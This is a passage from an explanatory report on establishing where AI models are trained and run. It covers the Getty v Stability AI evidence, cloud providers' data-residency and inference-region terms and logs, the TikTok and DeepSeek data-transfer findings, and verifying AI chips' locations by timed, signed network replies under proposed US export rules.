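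Their evidence had weaknesses. An IT specialist accepted that his search for the laptops available to Stability in the UK was flawed, and the judge found that one of the DeepFloyd scientists "was not a candid witness". Neither Mostaque nor the chief technical officer gave evidence. Getty asked the court to hold their absence against Stability, but Smith declined. Nobody had tried to find out whether the two men were available, and Getty had not identified in any detail what they could have told the court.

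Getty had the burden of proof, so it needed its own evidence and could not rely on gaps in Stability's. A flawed search might have missed a laptop, but that would not show that the laptop held any pictures. Getty abandoned the claim after the witnesses had finished, explaining in a letter of 20 June 2025 that the decision "reflects the impact of oral evidence". Taylor Wessing found no "smoking gun" linking the activities to the UK, and thought it quite possible that no infringement had happened there. It also noted that Stability had kept poor records, which made the history harder to reconstruct.

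Some accounts of the case now claim more than the court found. AIPPI's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, for example, states as a fact that the training "took place in the US", which the court never found. In paragraph 48 of the trial judgment, Smith notes that Stability had always said the training happened on its AWS cluster outside the UK. But Stability had not asked for a declaration of this, so she wrote that she "need make no finding on the point".

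The confusion is understandable, because elsewhere in the judgment the judge records that the cluster was outside the UK and that it was "now accepted" that training and development did not take place there. Getty's concession settled the matter between the two companies for that trial, but it didn't identify the country where the training had taken place, and the court did not weigh the evidence and decide the point itself. The bill, the region settings and the witnesses' evidence make a US location very likely. Anyone who needs to prove it in another case should cite that evidence, because the court made no finding on the country.

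In December 2025 the parties argued again, this time over the wording of the final order. Getty wanted it to describe the claims as discontinued, because it worried that Stability might use the word "dismissed" in the American proceedings, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The judge, Smith, dismissed the claims but required the order to state that Getty had pursued them up to closing submissions and then abandoned them. She explained in a further ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), that she wanted to prevent any later suggestion that the court had decided them.

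### An inference that succeeded

Getty won a small part of the case with a different inference about place. Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with a distorted copy of a Getty watermark, or of one from its sister site iStock. For its trade mark claim, Getty first had to show that at least one real user in the UK had generated such a picture. It had no record of any particular user doing so. Smith nevertheless found that it had probably happened with some versions:

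| Version | Getty watermark | iStock watermark | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 | Yes | Yes | Examples from real users, tests in the UK and Stability's concession |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Yes | No | The same kinds of evidence, but no real example with an iStock watermark |
| XL and 1.6 | No | No | No real example after release, and signs that Stability had fixed the problem |

For the first group of versions, the finding covers only people who used Stability's own online services, because the court held that Stability was not responsible for the copies on the Munich researchers' pages.

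By October 2022, before version 2.0 existed, Stability's DreamStudio website had more than 1.5 million users, who had made over 170 million images. An article in the evidence estimated that people had made 12.59 billion images with all the variants of Stable Diffusion by August 2023, 690 million of them through Stability's official channels. Nobody knew what share came from the UK, but the judge reasoned that even a small fraction would be a very considerable number of images. For illustration, 1% of the DreamStudio total would be more than 1.7 million.

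She also relied on other evidence. Users had posted examples and complaints online, and people had written to Stability about the problem. Getty's solicitors had produced watermarks in the UK with prompts containing ordinary phrases such as "news photo" and "vector art", and there was evidence that real users wrote prompts like these. Stability conceded that watermarks appeared to a "non-trivial" extent in the version 1 models.

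For version 2, Stability pointed to two experiments, with 1,000 and 525 prompts, which had produced almost no watermarks. The judge was not persuaded that this showed watermarks never appeared in real use. A watermark that appears once in 10,000 images would probably be absent from tests this small but still appear many times among millions.

Getty's two inferences were each about an event in the UK that nobody had recorded. Getty had the burden of proof for both, and in both cases a single instance would have been a start. But there was plenty of evidence that Stable Diffusion produced watermarks, including on computers in the UK, whereas nobody had found a single LAION picture on a Stability computer there. There were also millions of chances for a watermark to appear, compared with a few dozen employees who might have downloaded pictures (Getty's late document at first seemed to accuse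 31). And those employees did not act independently. If the normal practice was to leave the data on the American cluster, most of them would have followed it, so more London developers would not have made a UK download much more likely.

The same method failed for the XL and 1.6 models. Getty asked the judge to infer from the earlier models' watermarks that these models produced them too, but she refused. Internal messages indicated that Stability had filtered the training data to deal with watermarks, and Stability's expert assumed from the test results that the filtering had improved. Users had posted watermarks from the earlier versions on Reddit, but Getty's staff and lawyers searched Reddit, Twitter and Discord and found none from the released versions of XL and 1.6. The very large number of images counted against Getty here, because it made the lack of examples harder to explain. Once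 there was evidence of a change, the behaviour of an organisation's earlier models was not enough to establish what a later one did.

Getty might have found better evidence in the 243 million images that DreamStudio users had generated, which Stability held. Stability's lawyers said that transferring the images would take 472 hours and storing them would be very expensive, and Getty agreed not to ask for them. The judge remarked that Getty could have analysed or sampled the images, and could not now complain that the result might have been different.

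Stability later asked for permission to challenge the findings about UK users, arguing that the evidence could not support them. Smith refused, saying they were "neither wrong nor rationally insupportable".

### The appeal

Getty does have permission to appeal on another point, which could make the place of training less important. UK law also prohibits importing an "infringing copy", which includes an article whose making in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that this describes the weights of Stable Diffusion wherever Stability trained them. The judge rejected the argument because the weights had never contained a copy of Getty's pictures, but in December 2025 she allowed Getty to take the question to the Court of Appeal. Getty had until 3 February 2026 to file, according to CMS, and in May 2026 Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* listed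 the appeal as pending.

If Getty wins, a copyright owner may be able to sue over a model trained abroad and distributed in the UK without proving that any training happened in the UK. Where the model runs would still matter, because people who download Stable Diffusion bring its weights into the country, whereas those who use it through DreamStudio send prompts to servers abroad and receive only the pictures.

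## Checking a provider's claim about where prompts are processed

People who use a model on someone else's servers can't see where those servers are, so they mostly rely on data residency, a provider's promise to store data, and sometimes process it, in a stated country or area. A practitioner quoted in InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) said a big Dutch bank would not use Anthropic's Claude models through Microsoft's cloud because the service had no option to keep processing in Europe.

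### The path of one request

Suppose a company in Munich uses Tarn 2 through an API, an interface that lets the company's own software send prompts to the provider. The software encrypts a prompt and sends it to an address that begins with "eu". After that:

1. A front-end server decrypts the prompt and checks the customer's account. A network company may run this server for the provider.
2. A router looks for a data centre that has a copy of the model and some spare capacity.
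3. GPUs in that data centre compute the answer, which returns to Munich through the front-end server.
4. The provider saves a record of the request in a log store, sometimes with the prompt and the answer.

The software in Munich connects only to the front-end server. Looking up that server's address might place it in Frankfurt even if the GPUs were in Virginia.

Telnyx, a smaller provider with GPUs in five regions, is unusually open about where it processes requests. It tries to process each one in the region nearest the address the customer calls, but uses the next fastest region if that one is full or has failed. Users of Claude on Microsoft's cloud told InfoQ in July 2026 that they could call an address in Sweden, but that under the "Global Standard" option the output could be computed anywhere. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock*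 describes an AWS customer that required processing in London, "not merely called from London".

### Global, multi-country and single-region options

A global option lets the provider compute the output in any of its regions. A multi-country option limits the computation to an area such as the EU, and a single-region option limits it to one group of data centres.

Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers, has a global option in which the customer calls Bedrock in a "source" region and Bedrock picks a "destination" region to compute the output. Bedrock chooses based on spare capacity, delay and the availability of the model, and tries to use the source region, according to AWS's *Unlock global AI inference scalability using new global cross-Region inference*. AWS warns that the destination can be a region the customer has never enabled in its own account.

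The global option is also about 10% cheaper than the multi-country one. OpenAI and Anthropic charge 10% extra to restrict the location on their newer models. A customer who has not thought about location will probably end up with the least restricted service, because it is cheaper and often the default.

The names of multi-country options can be misleading. In May 2026, the "EU data zone" in Foundry, Microsoft's service for AI models, included regions in Norway and Switzerland, which are not in the EU. Yet a Microsoft privacy page describes processing in "any other European Union Member Nation". Anyone who relied on that page would have wrongly ruled out Norway and Switzerland as places where the processing could happen.

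The zone for Asia is even vaguer. Hamamoto (2026), in *If You Pick Azure's Data Zone, How Much Actually Stays in Japan?*, describes an IT manager who had told colleagues in an approval document that the data zone kept their data in Japan. Microsoft's wording allowed processing in "any Asia Pacific nation", and the company could add regions without notice. Microsoft listed five regions where customers could set up the service, but it did not limit the processing of prompts to them.

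An option described as single-region may process prompts in more than one region. An earlier version of Microsoft's deployment page described its "Standard" option as processing in a single region, while the privacy page allowed prompts to move between regions in the same geography. By September the deployment page also allowed this. For a customer in Japan, processing could move between Tokyo and Osaka, so the accurate claim is that it happens "in Japan".

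Tighter limits also leave fewer models to choose from. Hamamoto counted 37 entries for OpenAI models available from Microsoft's Tokyo region under the global option. Only five were available under Standard, and three of those don't generate text. Customers who reserved capacity in advance had 15.

### What the providers promise

The main promises of OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, whose terms are in Anthropic's *Data residency*, differ a good deal:

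| Service | Where it stores saved content | Where it computes outputs | Does it report the place for each request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | One of ten regions, if the customer qualifies | In the chosen region for the US, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates | No field described |
| Anthropic's API | The US only | The US, or anywhere (the default) | Yes, in the response |
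| Microsoft Foundry, models hosted by Microsoft | The customer's chosen geography | Anywhere, in a data zone, or in the chosen geography | No field described |
| Amazon Bedrock | The source region, with exceptions | Anywhere, in a multi-country area, or in one region | Yes, in the customer's log |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Not covered by the processing setting | The US, or anywhere | Yes, through the same setting as Anthropic's API |

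Google also manages a separate version of Claude, with its own regional prices. Anthropic tells customers who use Claude through Google or Bedrock that inference runs "in your cloud tenant", according to InfoQ. A tenant is a customer's account with a cloud provider, so this phrase doesn't identify a country.

Customers can easily mistake a promise to store data in a country for a promise to process it there. If a customer chooses Canada for OpenAI's API, OpenAI stores the data in Canada but may process prompts, and temporarily store them, elsewhere. The same is true for Australia, Japan, India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

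OpenAI's promise for the business versions of ChatGPT also depends on the type of chip. In Europe, the US and the United Arab Emirates, eligible customers can keep GPU work in their region. But other steps, such as extracting the text from an uploaded PDF, may happen elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*. A program in another country could therefore extract the text of a confidential contract before a GPU in Europe summarised it.

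### Abuse monitoring and support

Providers keep some prompts to check for misuse, and separate rules often apply to these copies. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. To use a region outside the US, a customer needs approval for controls that keep most of this content out of the logs. Even with these controls, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them.

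OpenAI's residency promise also excludes "system data", such as billing records, usage statistics and support requests. A customer who pastes a confidential prompt into a support request might therefore send it out of the region.

On Bedrock, prompts to some of Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5, are kept for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review them. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, these copies are stored in the destination region. With global routing, a prompt sent from Frankfurt could therefore be kept on another continent for up to 30 days. An earlier version of AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* stated that the data "remains stored only in the source Region", but the current version mentions this exception.

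The rules for Fable 5 have changed too. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that in June 2026 customers had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days with human review. AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS no longer shares this content with the models' developers and that its own staff do any review "within the AWS boundary". This boundary separates AWS from other companies, but staff inside it could be in any country. Anyone checking a past request needs the terms from that date, so dated copies are worth saving.

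Microsoft says that for the models it hosts itself in the European Economic Area, the employees who review flagged prompts are also in that area. This doesn't apply to Claude on Foundry, where flagged prompts could go to Anthropic for review. Where reviewers are matters because remote access to data can count as a transfer, as it did for TikTok.

### A log entry for one request

Suppose Tarn's developer sells its model through Bedrock, and the company in Munich calls it in Frankfurt with the EU option. AWS records such calls in CloudTrail, its log of customers' activity. An entry might give the time as 10:02 UTC on 14 September 2026, the source region as eu-central-1 (Frankfurt), and a request number. Under "additionalEventData", the "inferenceRegion" field would be eu-north-1 (Stockholm).

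The output was therefore computed in Sweden, according to AWS. Someone who read only the source region would place it in Germany. The log's location doesn't show where the work happened, because AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* explains that CloudTrail always keeps its entries in the source region. The entry also leaves out the prompt and the answer, so the customer should save the request number with each answer to match it to its log entry later.

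AWS wrote this entry, so it is only the provider's own statement. It is still much better evidence than a general promise, because it concerns one request and AWS's software recorded it automatically, before any dispute. An entry naming Virginia would be very strong evidence against a claim of EU processing, since AWS would have little reason to invent it. The Stockholm entry is weaker evidence for the claim, because a logging fault or a dishonest provider could produce the same value. The entry also doesn't identify the building.

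If the entry is missing but 96 of the customer's other 100 requests that day ran in Frankfurt, Frankfurt is the best guess. This is an inference from general usage, however, and the probability for this particular request is not necessarily 96%. Bedrock moves requests elsewhere when capacity is short, so a request made at the busiest time of day would be less likely to have run there.

Anthropic tells customers in the response where their prompt was processed. They can set "inference_geo" to "us" or "global" for each request, and the usage section of the response has a field with the same name. In Anthropic's example, the field reads "us" for a request restricted to the US. This identifies the country but not the state or data centre. If the field read only "global" for an unrestricted request, it wouldn't identify any place.

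OpenAI lets administrators of a ChatGPT workspace see its region setting, but this setting doesn't record where any particular answer was computed.

### How to check a claim

A customer who wants to test a provider's claim can go through the evidence in this order:

1. Read the contract. It should deal with storage and processing separately, and it may let the provider move the work. AWS's terms allow it to process content from Bedrock-powered AI services in other regions, which AWS chooses, according to ConductAtlas' *Cross-Region Inference Content Processing*. A help page may not bind the provider unless the contract refers to it.
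2. Get the list of subcontractors, which data-protection law calls sub-processors, and find out what each one does and where. OpenAI, for example, uses Cloudflare to decrypt requests to its US and EU addresses within those regions. Services that the customer connects are usually outside the promise. Anthropic's US-only setting doesn't change where a connected Slack or Google Drive account processes data, according to Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization*.
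3. Check the configuration of every project, since one employee in a hurry can choose a global option. Microsoft's customers can block that type of deployment altogether. On Bedrock, a rule that forbids a named region such as us-west-2 won't stop global routing, because AWS sets the requested region to "unspecified" for this check. The rule has to block that word.
4. Search the request logs for the whole period in dispute. CloudTrail's standard history goes back only 90 days, as AWS notes, so customers need to arrange longer storage beforehand. For one of Bedrock's newer endpoints, they also have to select inference calls for logging, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*.
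5. Ask for the audit report. OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* cites SOC 2 Type 2, a standard under which an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period. The customer should look for the dates, the services covered and any test of routing. An auditor who tested only passwords and backups has not checked where prompts go.
6. Send test requests. The first should be one that the settings forbid, which ought to produce an error. After that, the customer can send ordinary requests and look up each one in the log.

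If 1% of requests left the EU, 300 test requests sent at random times would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one that did. But 300 requests sent on a quiet Sunday would be a poor sample, because the router is most likely to send work abroad when it is busy. A customer with a complete log can search all of it instead of relying on a sample.

Anyone who sends test requests still has to rely on the provider's log to find out where they were processed. Asking the chatbot where it is running provides hardly any independent evidence. Network timing and signed statements from the hardware can provide more.

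These steps are unlikely to uncover a stored copy that the provider itself has overlooked, because a customer can test where a new request goes but cannot search the provider's disks.

### TikTok's corrected statement

The Irish inquiry into TikTok shows how hard such copies are to find, even for a regulator. It began in September 2021, according to RTÉ's *TikTok to appeal €530m fine by Irish data watchdog*. It had been running for nearly three and a half years when TikTok found that it had been wrong to deny storing data in China.

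TikTok made the correction itself. In April 2025 it reported the stored data and described them as limited, according to the Kildare Nationalist's *TikTok fined €530 million by Ireland’s watchdog* (2025). The Irish regulator announced its decision on 2 May.

The decision covers only remote access by staff in China, though the fine is sometimes mistaken for a penalty for storing data there. The Irish Data Protection Commission expressed "deep concern" about the inaccurate information and, on 4 July 2025, opened a separate inquiry into the storage.

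By then, TikTok had told the Irish Data Protection Commission that it had deleted the data. Deletion protects the users but also removes the most direct evidence of what was on the servers. The new inquiry would probably have to rely on logs, backups and TikTok's own account to establish how much data the servers had held and for how long.

TikTok's admission is good evidence that the storage happened, because it was against the company's interests and contradicted what the company had said for years. TikTok's description of the data as limited is less reliable, because the company had missed the data for so long that it might not have found all of it.

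### Where DeepSeek's app sent prompts

South Korea's regulator found the problem itself, and much faster. The Chinese company DeepSeek launched its chatbot app there in January 2025. The Personal Information Protection Commission began investigating after the app became popular, and suspended new downloads in February, according to CADE's *Privacy violations*. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had not fully taken South Korean privacy law into account.

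On 24 April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without proper consent. The recipients included at least three companies in China and one in the United States, and the privacy policy had not mentioned the transfers when the service launched.

One recipient of data from DeepSeek's chatbot was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's parent, ByteDance. It received users' prompts and information about their devices, networks and apps, according to MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025). DeepSeek told South Korea's privacy commission that it had used Volcano Engine to improve the user experience and had blocked the transfer of prompts from 10 April, according to a report on GDN Online.

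The commission recommended that DeepSeek immediately delete the prompts it had transferred and appoint a representative in South Korea. The recommendation would have the same effect as an official order if DeepSeek accepted it within ten days, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

An app is easier to examine from outside than a company's storage. Investigators can install it on a test phone, type in prompts and record which servers the phone contacts. This can reveal a recipient that the privacy policy omits, but not where that recipient sends the data next. That limit makes DeepSeek's explanation to the commission valuable, because the company itself confirmed that the prompts went to Volcano Engine.

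The finding shows who received the prompts more clearly than it shows which machines held them. Volcano Engine is based in Beijing, but a cloud company can have servers in many cities. The finding also does not establish where DeepSeek computed its answers, since a company can send a copy of a prompt to one place and process it in another.

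## Testing a machine's location by network delay and signed hardware identity

Anyone who can send a message to a machine and time the reply can calculate the machine's maximum distance. The calculation uses the speed of light as the upper limit on the signal's speed, so it doesn't depend on the provider's records.

### The distance limit

Internet traffic mostly goes through glass fibre, where light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. In t milliseconds a signal can cover at most 200t kilometres. A round trip has to fit the journey there and the journey back into that distance, so the machine that replied can be no further away than half of it:

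maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), an early study of the idea by the think tank IAPS (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), uses the one-way time instead, so its rule is 200 kilometres per millisecond. Applying that rule to a round-trip time doubles the estimated distance.

Suppose a contract places a machine in Frankfurt, but a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) in Singapore gets a reply from it in 4 milliseconds. The machine is within 400 kilometres of the server. A reply from Frankfurt, about 10,000 kilometres away, would take at least 100 milliseconds, so the machine is not there. It could still be outside Singapore, for example in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away.

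If the reply takes 200 milliseconds, the machine could be up to 20,000 kilometres away. That is halfway round the Earth, so the result rules out almost no location. It also doesn't show that the machine is far from Singapore, because traffic takes detours and waits in queues, and a machine can delay its reply on purpose. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 kilometres, although the direct distance is about 7,500. It also found that the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

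A sensible tester sends many messages and uses the fastest reply. A cautious one might also allow for radio or satellite links, which carry signals at nearly the speed of light and raise the limit to 150 kilometres per millisecond of round-trip time. Nobody can beat that limit, but using it makes it harder for an honest machine to prove that it is nearby. Based on some experiments with real landmarks, IAPS thought that machines close enough to pass such a test might still fail it more than half the time.

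The result applies only to the time of the test. A fast reply from Tarn's Finnish servers in December would not show where those servers were in April, when the training run was under way.

### Overlapping circles

Each landmark's limit is a circle on the map, and the machine must be somewhere inside all of them. Suppose someone had tested Tarn's servers during the run, and a landmark in Helsinki got a reply in 2 milliseconds. The 200-kilometre circle excludes Stockholm, about 400 kilometres away, but includes Tallinn in Estonia. Suppose a second landmark, in Tampere, also got a reply in 2 milliseconds. Its circle excludes Tallinn, which is about 235 kilometres from Tampere, and the area inside both circles is mostly southern Finland and the sea. If the two circles had not overlapped, at least one of the measurements or the landmarks' recorded positions would have to be wrong.

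Most people who want to locate a server instead look up its IP address (its number on the internet) in a database. These databases rely largely on registration records and other clues about who uses an address, but a company can register addresses in one country and use them in another. A user can also route traffic through a machine elsewhere. IAPS mentions a demonstration that fooled a system of this type for less than $120. Satellite positioning is no better, since researchers have faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and real signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre.

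Timing locates only the machine that sent the reply. For the company in Munich, that would be the provider's front-end server, not the GPUs. Timing the model's answer doesn't help, because the delay includes the time the model needs to compute it. If the full answer takes two seconds, the upper limit on the distance to the GPUs is 200,000 kilometres, about five times the distance around the Earth.

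To time the right machine, the tester needs a program running on it, which usually means renting the whole server.

### A test on rented chips

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tried this on rented cloud GPUs. One machine was supposed to be in Sofia. They timed its connections to 48 public landmarks, got usable results from 30, and drew a circle for each of those 30. Then they checked which of eleven cities, including Sofia, were inside all the circles.

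| Candidate city | Furthest distance outside any circle (km) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 13,191 | Rejected |
| Buenos Aires | 8,416 | Rejected |
| Singapore | 6,960 | Rejected |
| São Paulo | 6,756 | Rejected |
| Tokyo | 6,090 | Rejected |
| San Francisco | 6,051 | Rejected |
| Johannesburg | 5,483 | Rejected |
| Mumbai | 3,264 | Rejected |
| New York | 3,158 | Rejected |
| Reykjavik | 0 | Accepted |
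| Sofia (claimed) | 0 | Accepted |

The paper describes this as rejecting 9 of 11 decoys, but its table lists ten decoys and the claimed site. The score is also less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the decoys were on other continents. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, and the only other European city on the list, Reykjavik, passed. The test is good evidence that the machine was not in New York, but it might well have accepted Vienna or Athens as the machine's location.

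Alpay and Alpay used two other clues to rule out Reykjavik. The machine's network belonged to a Bulgarian telecoms company, and its traffic entered the network of Cloudflare, an internet services company, at Sofia. Both clues fit the claim, but neither physically limits where the machine could be, and the network's ownership is the sort of registration record that address databases use.

A separate test, on a rented machine with an Nvidia B200 chip, was much more precise. This time the messages went to the machine from RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices, called probes, around the world. Of the 169 probes that got a response, one measured a round trip of less than a millisecond, which is physically impossible from its distant registered location, so that location was probably wrong. If it had been treated as correct, no place on Earth would have fit all the measurements.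 Alpay and Alpay looked for the location that agreed with the most probes, which meant discarding this one. Measurements from the other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and excluded all 11 decoys.

The precision came mostly from one nearby probe, which received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, limiting the distance to 79 kilometres. For an older V100 chip, the nearest reliable landmark set a limit of 298 kilometres, so the result was less precise. One faulty probe is easy to identify among 169, but with only three landmarks it could be hard to tell which was wrong.

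### Which machine replied

These timings can't show which chip is at the other end. A provider that claimed to have GPUs in Finland could put one cheap server there to answer test messages and keep the GPUs somewhere else.

Alpay and Alpay tried to deal with this by measuring how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different parts of its memory. The pattern of delays acts as a hardware fingerprint. It hardly changed during six hours of heavy use, and it distinguished two chips with 100% accuracy, but they were different products, so this doesn't show that the method can distinguish two B200s. The paper relies on earlier research for that. The link between the fingerprint and the location is also weak. The timed replies came from a network port on the host machine, while a program on the GPU produced the fingerprint. Hashing the two sets of results together makes later changes detectable,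 but it doesn't prove that both sets came from the same machine.

A stronger solution is for the manufacturer to give each chip a private key, a secret number that should never leave the chip, and publish a matching public key. The chip signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. If the landmark sends a new random number to sign each time, nobody can answer with a signature they recorded earlier.

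The signature is evidence of location only when the reply is also timed. A chip in Frankfurt can sign a number sent by a landmark in Singapore, and a server in Singapore could forward the number to Frankfurt and return the signed reply as its own. But the round trip to Frankfurt takes at least 100 milliseconds, so if the signature arrives within 4 milliseconds, whatever holds the key is within 400 kilometres of the landmark.

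Signing also takes time, and every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the distance limit. The method also assumes the key exists only inside the chip. If somebody has copied it, the landmark may be measuring the delay to a different machine that holds the copy.

### A location check, step by step

Governments are interested in this method because it could show whether a restricted chip has left the country where its buyer was supposed to use it. For example, a manufacturer might sell a chip to a company in Seoul, which is about 600 kilometres from Qingdao, on the Chinese coast.

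1. **Registration.** The manufacturer enters the chip's serial number, public key, buyer and intended location in a registry. If the chip changes hands, somebody has to update the entry. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends giving one organisation responsibility for knowing where every chip should be.
2. **Landmark.** The system chooses a trusted server in Seoul. IAPS thinks a few landmarks would be enough for all of Western Europe or North America, but cities closer to China or Russia would need their own. CSET wants an independent organisation to run them, to avoid conflicts of interest.
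3. **Signed challenge.** The landmark sends a new random number. The chip signs it and sends it back.
4. **Timing.** The landmark measures the round trip, repeats the test and keeps the shortest time that came with a valid signature.
5. **Verdict.** If the shortest time is under 6 milliseconds, the chip is less than 600 kilometres from the landmark and therefore not in Qingdao. If it is longer, the location is unconfirmed, and officials can ask the owner for an explanation or send an inspector.

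A slow reply should not count as proof of smuggling, since a bad connection has the same effect. This matters most near borders. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 kilometres from Kaliningrad in Russia, so to show that it is not in Kaliningrad, a chip in Gdansk would have to reply to a landmark in Gdansk in under 1 millisecond, and many honest owners could fail that test.

A fixed time limit is harder to cheat than a method that calculates the chip's most likely position, because added delays can shift the calculated position but can only make a chip fail the time limit. Both methods are vulnerable through their landmarks, which are ordinary servers that somebody could hack. IAPS describes research in which controlling a third of the landmarks moved the estimated position by about 700 kilometres.

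CSET compared these checks with other methods, including video inspections and having owners mail in their chips. It concluded that the best system would combine timed checks with physical inspections, and that its main benefits would be to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs. But it warned of "significant shortcomings" that had received too little attention.

IAPS put the precision of delay methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the technique and how near the landmarks are. In 2024, before anyone had built a software-only system for AI chips, it estimated that one would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET has more recently described a "feasible but non-trivial cost", so the IAPS figure may be too low. CSET still expects timed checks to be more cost-effective than inspections as the number of chips grows.

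### Nvidia's software

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips concerned, introduced software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. The customer installs a program that reports on each chip's health, use and configuration. It can also estimate each chip's location from the chip's own data and network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

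According to Nvidia's introduction to the software, it checks a chip's identity and settings by collecting measurements from the GPU, which signs them using a certificate on the device. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The software runs these checks daily or whenever the customer asks. They are available for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not for the older Hopper chips, which the software otherwise supports.

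The introduction does not explain how the software works out a location, so outsiders can't tell whether the signed identity and the network timing are part of the same test. If they are separate, the software could confirm that a chip is genuine and estimate where its host is without proving that the chip itself is there.

The software was optional at first, and Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that a smuggler could decline to install it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neocloud" providers (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. They would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS, the US export-control bureau, according to Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*.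 The software then covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware, so a court or regulator that wants to use the data as evidence might have to get it from the provider whose claim is in dispute.

### The Chip Security Act

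The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking for exported chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. On 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act is likely to become law, but it had not by early December.

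The March version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on restricted chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism had to allow, as far as practicable, reliable checks on whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company statements and location signals, so timed messages were not required. Eastland describes the current version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

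Even if the Act passes, a chip it covers won't necessarily have a record of timed replies. A company's statement would be much weaker evidence. Inspections could provide better evidence, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the March text calls only for "periodic" ones. If the owners know when inspectors are coming, they can move the chips beforehand. The requirement also appears to apply when a chip crosses a border or changes hands, which would leave out chips that were already abroad and stayed where they were.

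### Objections and replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's decision in November to require location software for some customers is better evidence that the company considers at least a basic version practical, but it doesn't show that the software can withstand a determined smuggler.

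Some companies also worry that a chip that reports its location might contain a backdoor for attackers or let a foreign government switch it off. Nvidia opposed proposals to put trackers in its hardware, saying "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Supporters reply that the Act would only locate chips, not disable them. Nvidia similarly says that its own software can't change a machine's settings and that anyone can read the code. But companies that worry about a remote off switch would have good reason to object to the stricter bill Foster plans for next year. It would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista* (2026).

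IAPS replies to privacy concerns that the checks would let owners prove roughly where their chips are, and would not allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring". A landmark needs only a signed random number from the chip, so the check reveals nothing about the chip's prompts or models. The reply is less convincing about location, because an owner can hardly refuse a check that the law requires, and IAPS accepts that very precise locations could be sensitive.

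Trade groups say that tracking would put off foreign buyers and help Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. IAPS expects the opposite, because a government that can check individual chips has less need to ban sales to whole countries. There is little evidence either way yet. Supporters also argue that BIS can't reliably tell where chips go after the first export. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that location checks would help the agency decide which cases to investigate with its limited staff.

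Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises the most important objection to location claims, arguing that a chip's location means little without knowing how it is being used. A GPU in Singapore might be running ordinary services for an American company, or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A timed and signed reply would not distinguish the two cases, so establishing where a model was trained or an answer computed also requires showing what the chip was doing.

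### What a trusted execution environment attests

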